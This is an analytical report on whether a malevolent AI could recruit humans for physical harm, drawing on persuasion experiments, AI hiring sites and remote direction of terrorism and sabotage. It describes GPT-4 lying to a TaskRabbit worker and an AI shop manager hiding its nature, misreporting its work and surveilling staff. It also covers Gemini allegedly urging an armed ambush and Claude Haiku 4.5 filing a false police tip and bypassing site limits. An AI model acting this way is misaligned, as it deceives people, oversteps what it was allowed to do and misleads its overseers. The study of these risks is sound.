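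The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument.

This is good evidence that a chatbot couldn't quietly turn its users into supporters of a cause while helping them with recipes and tax forms. It is less relevant to an AI that goes looking for helpers, because that AI can raise the subject itself, though it then has to get a reply from someone who didn't ask to hear from it.

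Political campaigns in the United States tried using AI to persuade voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million text messages through AI agents, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. These rates are low for a candidate who needs half the electorate, but 35,000 conversations would give an AI many chances to find a single helper. But the people who replied were willing to talk about an election, and a stranger's odd request would probably get fewer and warier replies.

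Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who were neither paid nor told about the experiment. They had AI systems post comments on a Reddit forum where users invite strangers to change their minds. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they report that the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as those of human users. The experiment caused an outcry because the users hadn't consented to it. The results show that AI can persuade people who aren't paid, but these users had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, which a suspicious target would avoid.

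Getting people's attention also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI can persuade a voter for $48–75, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. Most of the AI figure is the cost of getting attention, because the AI's labour is almost free.

### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

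Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. His prediction has come true if it means that AI can out-persuade the best available humans in a typed conversation with a stranger. But people who fear "superpersuasion" usually mean an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and no experiment has come near showing that. An AI that moved the average listener by 13 points on a 100-point scale left most people roughly where they were, and more than half of those who began as opponents were still not supporters at the end.

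In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a general reason to doubt the stronger idea, arguing that people are much harder to fool than popular accounts suggest. If listeners believed whatever speakers wanted them to, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile, so he expects people to have evolved ways of checking what they hear. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. On this view, propaganda works mostly on people who already like its message, which fits the finding about petitions.

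Mercier adds that people often hold alarming beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a false rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Many people said they believed it, but almost none of them acted as if they did. One man went there with a rifle and fired it, though nobody was hurt. The example supports Mercier's point about the general public, but that point is only partly reassuring, because an AI trying to get someone shot would need to persuade just one person.

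The AI experiments partly support Mercier's account. He accepts that good arguments change minds, which fits the finding that AI systems persuade people by supplying facts. But participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones, which is harder for his account to explain. A defender of Mercier could answer that participants had little reason to check, since being wrong about a policy proposal had no consequences for them. Someone asked to hand over their savings or break the law has much more reason to be careful.

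Some experiments have tried to make people more resistant to AI persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, while a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI offers some protection. Yet in the conspiracy experiment, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. A warning may have less effect when the AI has much better evidence, as it usually does against a conspiracy theory. A malevolent AI wouldn't announce its intentions, but a sufficiently strange request may put people on guard without a warning.

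Tadepalli objects that if AI persuasion were as powerful as the experiments suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it, and the results would be visible. Tadepalli finds almost no such results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans paid for about 90% of it, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models covered five, none of which had reached much of a real audience. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have already agreed to read long messages and may not care much about the topic.

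The election is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the money went on advertisements, and AI-made videos lack the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Elections also depend on many other things. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the US midterms, some of the AI-made videos were too absurd to believe, and experts warned that some foreign interference may not have come to light. But the trouble foreign campaigns had in reaching real users is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with the low response to the text messages.

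It is uncertain how far AI persuasion will improve. Elite debaters beat ordinary people by only 3.6 points, so human skill seems to have made a fairly small difference, which might suggest that AI will soon reach a ceiling too. But the AI systems beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points. Simon describes an earlier experiment with 19 models and more than 42,000 people, in which larger models were more persuasive and extra training aimed at persuasion mattered even more, so a developer who wanted a more persuasive AI would know what to try first. Tailoring the message to the individual did little, so the experiment doesn't support the common fear of an AI that finds each person's secret weakness.

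### What no experiment has asked people to do

Participants in these experiments gave up at most a few pounds or dollars. None had to break a law, lose a job or risk an injury, and researchers can't ethically ask people to do such things. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* says that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Researchers also can't extrapolate from a £1 donation to an act of sabotage, because the reasons to refuse sabotage are different as well as stronger. A person might give away a pound out of mild goodwill, but would need a powerful motive or a serious misunderstanding to damage a power station.

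The experiments also used text conversations between strangers. A voice on the phone might be more persuasive, or it might give the listener more chances to notice that something is wrong. An AI impersonating someone's manager or daughter would start with trust that no chatbot in these studies had. But a real friend might be able to quickly undo even long persuasion by an AI.

An AI writing to thousands of people could exploit a low rate of compliance, which would be hard to measure even in an experiment with a truly dangerous request. Suppose that researchers could run such an experiment, and that all 1,500 people who talked to the AI refused. If the true rate of compliance is p, the chance that everyone refuses is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.2%, so the experiment could not rule out that one person in 600 would have agreed.

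## Have people already carried out physical tasks for an AI?

People have already made deliveries, held up signs and staffed a shop because an AI system or an AI hiring service asked them to. Nearly all of the known tasks were harmless, and a human had usually set the AI's goal. In the most alarming case, a lawsuit alleges that a chatbot sent an armed man to attack a truck. Most of these cases happened outside a laboratory, so they give some idea of what people will do for an AI in ordinary life. Their relevance to a malevolent AI depends on who set the goal, whether the person knew an AI was involved, and what stopped or limited the harm.

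### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA test

In the best-known case, a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website. This happened during a test before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI included an excerpt of the exchange in the system card (a document on the model's risks) attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The excerpt drew more attention than the evaluators, ARC Evals, had expected, and they later published a fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*.

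According to the fuller account, the researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help. In the prompt, they told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no working browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out by hand and described the resulting page in text.

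GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the list. The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have had the same problem. The researcher then deleted the model's reasoning and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 followed the hint and sent the worker a screenshot.

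After solving that puzzle, the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and replied that it had a vision impairment. Five minutes later the worker sent the answer to a second puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before trying the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the test to avoid bothering the worker again, so GPT-4 never logged in.

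The researchers supplied the aim, the money and the idea of going back to the worker. GPT-4 generated the lie itself, although the fake name in the prompt may have suggested that some deception was acceptable. The test doesn't show that the lie was necessary. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle, and might have solved another for a customer who admitted to being a robot.

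### Hiring people through RentAHuman

Software can now hire people without a researcher operating a website for it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for tasks that the agents can't do themselves. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a program can send commands to the site through an API (a set of instructions that one piece of software accepts from another). An AI agent can also connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and people can use ordinary web pages.

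An agent can search the workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and book someone directly, or it can publish a listing that gives the task, the pay per worker and the number of places. Workers apply to the listing, and the agent chooses among them. The site holds the payment in escrow and releases it after the worker does the task and sends any proof the listing requires, such as a photograph.

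Many jobs seem to end without payment. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings that the site marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect free work from applicants and then close the listing.

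The researchers downloaded 303 public listings on February 20, 2026. A single listing can offer hundreds of places for workers, and these offered 12,049, of which workers had filled 295, or about 2.4%. At one point the paper describes the 295 as listings that were at least partly filled, but the number must be a count of places, because the paper's own breakdown has 168 listings still open and another 50 cancelled. The paper also attributes 194 of the 295 to just nine listings. A table elsewhere in the paper gives a lower rate of 0.8%. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads on the site was probably also a count of places.

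Few jobs were filled, but not for lack of willing people. The paper gives two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000, and even the lower one is 100 applications for every filled place. The median pay was $25 per worker. Applying takes a moment and most of the tasks were innocent, so we can't tell from these figures how many applicants would have done an unpleasant job. The figures do suggest that an AI with a little money could find someone for a simple errand in many cities.

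### Who posts the listings?

Of the 303 listings, 99 came through the API or the Model Context Protocol instead of the web pages. That doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, since a person can also send commands with a simple script. Mehta and Deshkumar found several signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some listings included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. But automated posting doesn't show that an AI decided for itself to hire someone.

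*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later examined 779 listings collected on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Humans had apparently posted 87% of them, a figure reported in the El País article *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). The poster was labeled as a human in 676 listings, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. Alexander Liteplo, the founder of RentAHuman, also told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

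The estimates of the share of AI posters, 33% in February and 9% in May, can't be compared because they were measured differently. The February figure is the share of listings submitted by software, while the May figure is based on labels that users or the site assign and nobody outside can check. In February, the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human, including all 99 that software had submitted. The labels could therefore miss many agents, and the February method could count people who use scripts. Automated posting does seem to have declined after the launch, from a high level in the first week to 24% of listings in the rest of February. The share of jobs that an AI thought of by itself is unknown but probably small.

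A few cases come close. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. A human had presumably asked it to help with the convention, but the agent chose the errand. An account called "Clawdia", connected through the Model Context Protocol, offered to pay someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar think automation explains these listings better than manual posting, though they can't rule out a human behind the accounts.

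Workers can't reliably tell whether a task comes from an AI or a person either. In October 2026, somebody stood in a square in Budapest for two hours, for $70, holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The idea came from Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site. Pérez Colomé also found a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason for the task.

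The Porto walk is good evidence for one part of the argument about cover stories. A person performed a physical act at a chosen place for a stranger, without knowing the purpose or whether the stranger was human, and the poster didn't need to invent an explanation. But the act was plainly harmless, and someone who will walk in circles for €9 may still ask questions when a stranger wants a heavy parcel left outside the same building.

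YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the site's listings asked for some action in the physical world. The share was 75% for listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot and 45% for those labelled human. This difference fits the idea that agents hire people mainly for what software can't do. But 30 of the 72 agent listings were for field research, and all 72 came from only 20 displayed names, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. The listings also record only what posters asked for, and more than half of them had been cancelled by the time of the study.

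### Abuse on the site and how to screen for it

Some posters already use RentAHuman for dishonest purposes. Mehta and Deshkumar each went through the 303 listings separately, compared their judgements and sorted the abusive ones into six kinds:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning an organisation and reporting the answers to an automated system |
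| Account fraud | 8 | Opening Gmail accounts in bulk for someone else |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following a page for $1, with 500 places on offer |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering at a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Posing as a software engineer in job interviews at $60 an hour |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

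Most of this is ordinary internet fraud. The listing that comes closest to a physical threat asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. A worker would have had no way to know whether the poster was an old friend, a debt collector or a stalker. If an AI were trying to hurt someone, finding out where that person was would be an early step, and a hired stranger could do it in good faith.

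Humans seem to have supplied the aims in the abusive listings. Mehta and Deshkumar report direct evidence in their data of malicious people using automation to post more listings. They have only suggestive evidence of agents hiring workers in ways their owners didn't intend, and they found no case of an outsider hijacking somebody else's agent to post a job. Abuse of this kind is also older than AI agents. Earlier studies they cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional website for hiring people, were abusive. That is a higher share than on RentAHuman.

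The researchers also tested whether simple rules could catch the abuse. They wrote seven, based on keywords and numerical limits. One flagged requests to open accounts, another flagged attempts to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, and a third flagged listings that combined many places with low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings. The researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one innocent. The site had no such screening at the time.

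The rules probably work less well than this result suggests. The researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings, so they knew what kinds of abuse the rules had to find. They also left obvious spam and test postings out of the count of false alarms. The six kinds of abuse in the table add up to only 35 listings, not 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A fair test would use new listings whose posters knew about the rules. Mehta and Deshkumar expect that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large job into small ones.

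Rules like these work because fraudulent listings use recognisable words. They would be less useful against an AI that broke a harmful plan into ordinary errands, because "collect a package here and leave it there at noon" reads the same whatever is in the package. To catch that, the site would have to compare listings or know who posted them. Checking posters' identities might help more than checking their words, though a malevolent AI could still pay a human to post for it.

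### Working for an AI manager

The errands on RentAHuman mostly last minutes or hours, but people have also taken permanent jobs under an AI manager. In April 2026, a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco, managed by an AI agent named Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers to run the shop. It also chose the products and commissioned a mural. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, runs it as an experiment on how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have.

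According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't at first tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. This resembles the lie in the CAPTCHA test, but nobody had set Luna a puzzle that required deceiving people. Luna had an ordinary business goal, and hiding that it was an AI helped it reach that goal.

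OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna also made false statements about its work in the shop, watched its employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. It made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. An AI that makes scheduling mistakes would struggle with a secret plan that needed every helper in the right place at the right time. But a system from spring 2026 made these mistakes, and scheduling errors are easier to fix than a lack of willing workers.

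Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company has also opened a café on the same model, where an AI agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offer. This arrangement limits the possible harm because the staff could complain to a human employer if either AI gave a dangerous order.

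The same arrangement limits how far the experiment supports the argument about a malevolent AI, because humans signed the lease, supplied the money and became the legal employer, much as a company team supported Prometheus in Tegmark's story. The shop does show that once the arrangements exist, people will take daily instructions from an AI in return for a wage.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

Unlike the people in the cases so far, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, allegedly came close to violence. His father sued Google over his death in March 2026. The complaint alleges that Gavalas, who had been using Google's Gemini chatbot for about two months, came to believe that it was a conscious being who loved him and needed to be freed. In September 2025, Gemini allegedly told him that a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to be its body, would stop at a storage facility near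 Miami's airport. It allegedly encouraged him to intercept the truck and stage an accident that would leave no witnesses, and he allegedly drove there with knives and tactical gear. No truck came. Gavalas died by suicide a few days later, and his father holds the chatbot partly responsible.

Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. The company said the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and acknowledged that its models are not perfect. The complaint is one side's account and includes only selected parts of a very long series of conversations.

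If the account is right, this case differs from the others because no human gave the AI a violent aim. That doesn't mean Gemini wanted a body, because a chatbot produces replies that fit the conversation so far, and Gavalas and Gemini may have built up a story together. The danger didn't depend on what Gemini wanted. If a real truck had arrived, its driver would have faced the same armed man.

Gavalas knew that he was talking to an AI. Telling people when they are talking to an AI is a common proposal for protecting them, and it might well have put the TaskRabbit worker on guard, but it offers little protection to someone whose false beliefs are about the AI itself. According to Google, the chatbot reminded Gavalas that it was an AI and he had the number of a hotline, but neither was enough to protect him.

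According to the complaint, the attack didn't happen because the chatbot had invented the truck. That was luck more than a safeguard, since a malevolent AI with internet access could look up a real delivery and would have reason to choose a real target. But it couldn't count on finding someone like Gavalas. Almost none of the chatbot's very many users have done anything similar, and a person in severe distress is an unreliable helper for a plan with many steps. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that an AI could get some person to hurt someone than that it could organise a catastrophe.

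### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI could also try to get the police to act against someone. Unlike most possible intermediaries, police officers act on messages from strangers as part of their job, and they have the power to search homes and make arrests. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police.

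In an automated test, Claude made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages had a form for information about a killing. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. Claude left the optional fields for a name and contact details blank.

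Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and perform them on live websites, but no human had asked for a false tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. After reviewing the transcript, Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. This is plausible, since the tip served no visible purpose. If it's right, an AI can give the police a false statement without having a harmful goal.

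The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. The police didn't know that an AI had written to them until the company told them. Officials haven't explained why the filter caught the tip, so it's unclear whether a more careful one would have got through. This one was also too vague to send anyone to a particular address. A tip that named a real person and gave convincing details could do more damage, although detectives would normally check it before acting.

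AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and alerted the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks investigating it before anyone at the company noticed.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using shortened web addresses to get around a limit on what the model could fetch. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form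 but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another page asking for confirmation. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the company considers most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it couldn't finish a task as given.

The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects, and none of them is known to have led a person to do anything physical. It still switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That prevents a model from writing to the police during another test, but it doesn't apply to agents that Anthropic's customers run on the open internet.

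## How much harm do people cause by directing others from a distance?

People have often directed violence by others they never meet, and these cases are the closest available test of what an AI without a body could do. Members of Islamic State have guided attackers by messaging app, European governments accuse Russian intelligence services of hiring saboteurs online, and gang leaders have ordered attacks from prison. The people giving directions can only send messages and sometimes money, much like an AI. They also ask for serious crimes, which no experiment on persuasion has done.

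### Islamic State's virtual planners

From about 2014, members of Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that then held large parts of Syria and Iraq, contacted sympathisers abroad and encouraged or instructed them to carry out attacks. Terrorism researchers call these members virtual planners. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) found that planners had communicated with the suspects in at least eight of the 38 IS-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017.

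The only people who died in these American cases were attackers. In 2015, two men in Texas exchanged more than 100 messages with a contact abroad on the morning of their attack, but a police officer stopped them within seconds. Apart from the attackers, the only person hurt was a security guard, who was wounded in the ankle. Between 2014 and 2017, six other jihadist attacks in the United States killed 74 people, all by attackers with no known operational link to IS. So contact with a planner doesn't seem to have made attackers deadlier, and it may have made them easier to catch.

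Informers were a common cause of failure. One planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, arranged for a recruit in the United States to receive $700 and introduced the recruit to a supposed ally who was an FBI informant. Another of his recruits plotted with three accomplices who all worked for the FBI. Al-Sudani had no way to check who these people were.

Planners did more damage in Europe. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens report that one of them, Rachid Kassim, is thought to have orchestrated more than half (at least nine) of the 17 plots that the French authorities foiled in 2016. Investigators also linked him to at least two attacks that were carried out, which killed two people at a police officer's home and an elderly priest. On these rough figures, about two in eleven of the plots linked to him succeeded.

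*Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) counted 38 plots in Europe with some link to IS between 2014 and November 2016, and 19 of them involved online instruction. But most of the deaths in that period came from three attacks with no known online instruction, in Paris, Brussels and Nice. IS had trained and sent the Paris and Brussels attackers, and no evidence emerged that the Nice attacker had been in contact with terrorists abroad.

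More recently, planners have worked for Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province*, Krause (2025) examined seven plots in Europe linked to ISKP between 2020 and 2024. The authorities foiled all seven, although the branch may have had as many as 80 remote planners. In three of them, the suspects tried and failed to get weapons or explosives. Krause adds that remotely guided recruits usually lack military training and fighting experience, so their plots are less complex than those of the cell that attacked Paris and Brussels.

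In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, and American officials blamed the same branch, ISKP. Russian investigators say that a handler guided the gunmen through a messaging app. Their account is hard to check, and Russia has also blamed Ukraine for the attack. If they are right about the handler, this one remotely guided plot killed many times more people than all of Kassim's plots combined.

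### Sabotage by recruits hired online

The people who carry out sabotage in Europe for Russia mostly do it for money. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, maintains a list of incidents with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) attributes 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 to Russia and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95% of them were not formally affiliated with Russian intelligence. Even those who sympathised with Russia were nearly always willing to take payment. The Kremlin has denied Western accusations that it is running a sabotage campaign.

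The number of incidents depends heavily on what researchers count. ICCT includes graffiti and posters as well as arson and explosions. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* counts only arson and serious sabotage, which rose from 12 acts in 2023 to 34 in 2024. The analyst Seth Jones, cited by Small Wars Journal (2025), found only four cases of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) recorded 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025.

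The IISS figures come from a paper summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). In the 12 months to September 2026, the institute recorded 14 arson attacks, up from seven, and 11 incidents involving explosives, up from four. Arson made up 16% of all recorded incidents and explosives 12%, which implies a total of about 90. Nearly three-quarters involved neither.

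People who direct attacks from a distance can hire help cheaply. ICCT found that about half of the perpetrators had travelled to the target country for the job, and that most of these received only a few hundred euros. Recruiters offered between $1,500 and $3,000 for an arson attack to reporters from the news outlet Vot Tak who were posing as job seekers, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks*. A British man who organised a warehouse fire in London was due £9,000, but his handlers reportedly reduced the payment because he hadn't waited for their final approval.

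That detail comes from The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The newspaper found that the authorities had thwarted more plots than saboteurs had carried out, though it gave no exact share. It blamed the failures on the use of amateurs, who are less competent than trained officers and worse at keeping an operation secret.

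The worst results so far have been costly fires. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reported that one in 2024 destroyed a shopping centre in Warsaw but hurt nobody. The IISS recorded no casualties in the operations it reviewed, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Some incidents nearly caused casualties. In November 2025, a train narrowly missed a section of Polish railway track that saboteurs had blown up. In August 2026, a drone carrying explosives failed to detonate at Leipzig/Halle airport, and Germany blamed Russia for the attack. The IISS now considers an incident with mass casualties increasingly likely.

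Russia's more dangerous operations seem to rely less on strangers. One of the men who attacked the Polish railway reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence. ICCT found that committed supporters of Russia were paid more than other recruits, arguably because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Russia's own intelligence officers handle the highly skilled operations against the most important targets, according to the IISS, as reported by The Insider.

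The campaign hasn't achieved its main aim. The IISS found no significant reduction in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. But the results might satisfy a director with a more modest aim. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote a study of how Russia pays for sabotage, argues in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and use up security services' resources.

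### Gang leaders in prison

Gang leaders in prison are also cut off from the people who act for them, though usually less completely, since they have visitors and fellow prisoners. ICCT mentions several sabotage operations attributed to Russia that prisoners organised from inside prison.

The best-known example of large-scale violence directed from prison comes from Brazil. Prisoners in the state of São Paulo founded a gang called the First Capital Command, or PCC, in 1993. In May 2006, the state began moving hundreds of its members to a remote high-security prison, and the gang's imprisoned leaders ordered attacks in response. Members attacked police stations and buses, and prisoners rioted in more than 70 prisons. The gang killed more than 40 police officers and prison guards. Several hundred people died within about ten days, and police taking revenge apparently killed many of them.

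The PCC's leaders had thousands of members, many of them armed and used to following the gang's orders, so they didn't have to persuade strangers. A member who expects to go to prison one day also has a strong reason to obey the people who control it, because they can protect or punish him there. An AI could threaten someone by message, but it couldn't be in prison with him to carry out the threat.

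São Paulo shows how much harm gang leaders can cause from prison, but any success rate for their orders would be unreliable. Police and courts learn of an order mainly when somebody carries it out, intercepts it or informs on the sender. An order that a gang member quietly ignores leaves almost no trace. The costs are equally hard to establish, because gang members may act out of loyalty, fear or hope of promotion and receive no separate payment.

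### Many small harms and few large ones

Most of the remotely directed acts in these cases failed or did limited damage, but a few killed many people, so anyone who judged the danger by the typical plot would badly underestimate it. If a handler did direct the Moscow attack, that attack did more harm than all the virtual planners' other known plots combined.

The success rates are much less certain than this general pattern, because researchers can count only the plots they know about. Two of the eleven known plots linked to Kassim succeeded. If another 20 recruits had given up without being noticed, the true success rate would be 2 in 31, or about 6%. If police had instead mistaken five other successful attacks linked to Kassim for unrelated crimes, it would be 7 in 16, or about 44%.

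Both kinds of error probably occur. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added to its list in February 2026, 29 had happened before the period the update covered and came to light only later. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. However, some foiled plots might never have become attacks. Prosecutors dropped the charge of planning an attack in one of Krause's seven cases and never brought it in another. FBI informants may also have encouraged people who would otherwise have done nothing.

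Large attacks are harder to miss than small ones. Police may record a fire in an empty warehouse as an accident, but they will investigate a massacre at length and are likely to find any messages from a handler. Researchers can therefore be more confident that remote direction has produced few large attacks than that most remotely directed attempts fail.

The directors' aims also affect the results. Russia may have limited the damage deliberately, since a massacre in a NATO country could provoke a military response. The lack of deaths in its sabotage campaign is therefore weak evidence that hired strangers couldn't kill many people. IS wanted as many deaths as possible, so its planners' failures are better evidence of what remote direction can achieve.

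### What an AI would add

An AI could do some of the directors' work much more cheaply. It could talk to thousands of recruits at once, at any hour and in any language, and remember every conversation. ISKP already uses AI to help translate its propaganda, and Krause attributes part of the group's success in contacting people in Europe to its output in many languages.

An AI would also be easier to replace than a human planner. Targeted strikes killed three members of the main English-speaking group of IS planners in 2015 and 2016. The number of American plots involving planners fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016, although the strikes may not have been the only reason. A copy of an AI could take over another copy's conversations immediately if it had the records and a computer to run on.

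Human directors can already reach a huge number of people. The Insider reports that Vot Tak found more than 20 million adverts containing concealed offers of sabotage work in job-search chats since the start of 2026. The IISS recorded only about 90 incidents in a year. The comparison is loose, because many adverts were probably copies, some appeared in chats outside Europe, and their source is uncertain. Still, a shortage of adverts can't explain why there are so few incidents.

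An AI would probably help more after somebody replied. It could answer every applicant and supervise each recruit closely, while a human handler has to divide their attention. Closer supervision might prevent some mistakes, such as acting before final approval. It would help less if a recruit couldn't get a weapon or lacked physical skills. The attackers in Texas had plenty of contact with their adviser, but a competent police officer still stopped them.

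Even if an AI planned no better than human directors, more attempts could make a large disaster more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each incident has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing mass casualties. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is then about 9% with 90 incidents and about 59% with 900. Police would respond to such an increase, and ten times as many recruits would include many more informers, but a large number of dangerous acts could still lead to a catastrophe by chance, without an overall plan.

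### What an AI would lack

Sympathisers valued the human directors' approval because it came from a movement they wanted to join, and an AI has no such movement of its own. Al-Sudani promised one recruit that he would vouch for him to IS after the attack, and other sympathisers asked the planner Junaid Hussain for his blessing.

An AI could pretend to belong to such a group, though. Undercover FBI agents have successfully posed as IS supporters online, which suggests that recruits can be fooled by someone who only claims to be a member. Undercover agents can also fool the director, as al-Sudani found, and an AI that contacted thousands of strangers would give the police thousands of chances to do so.

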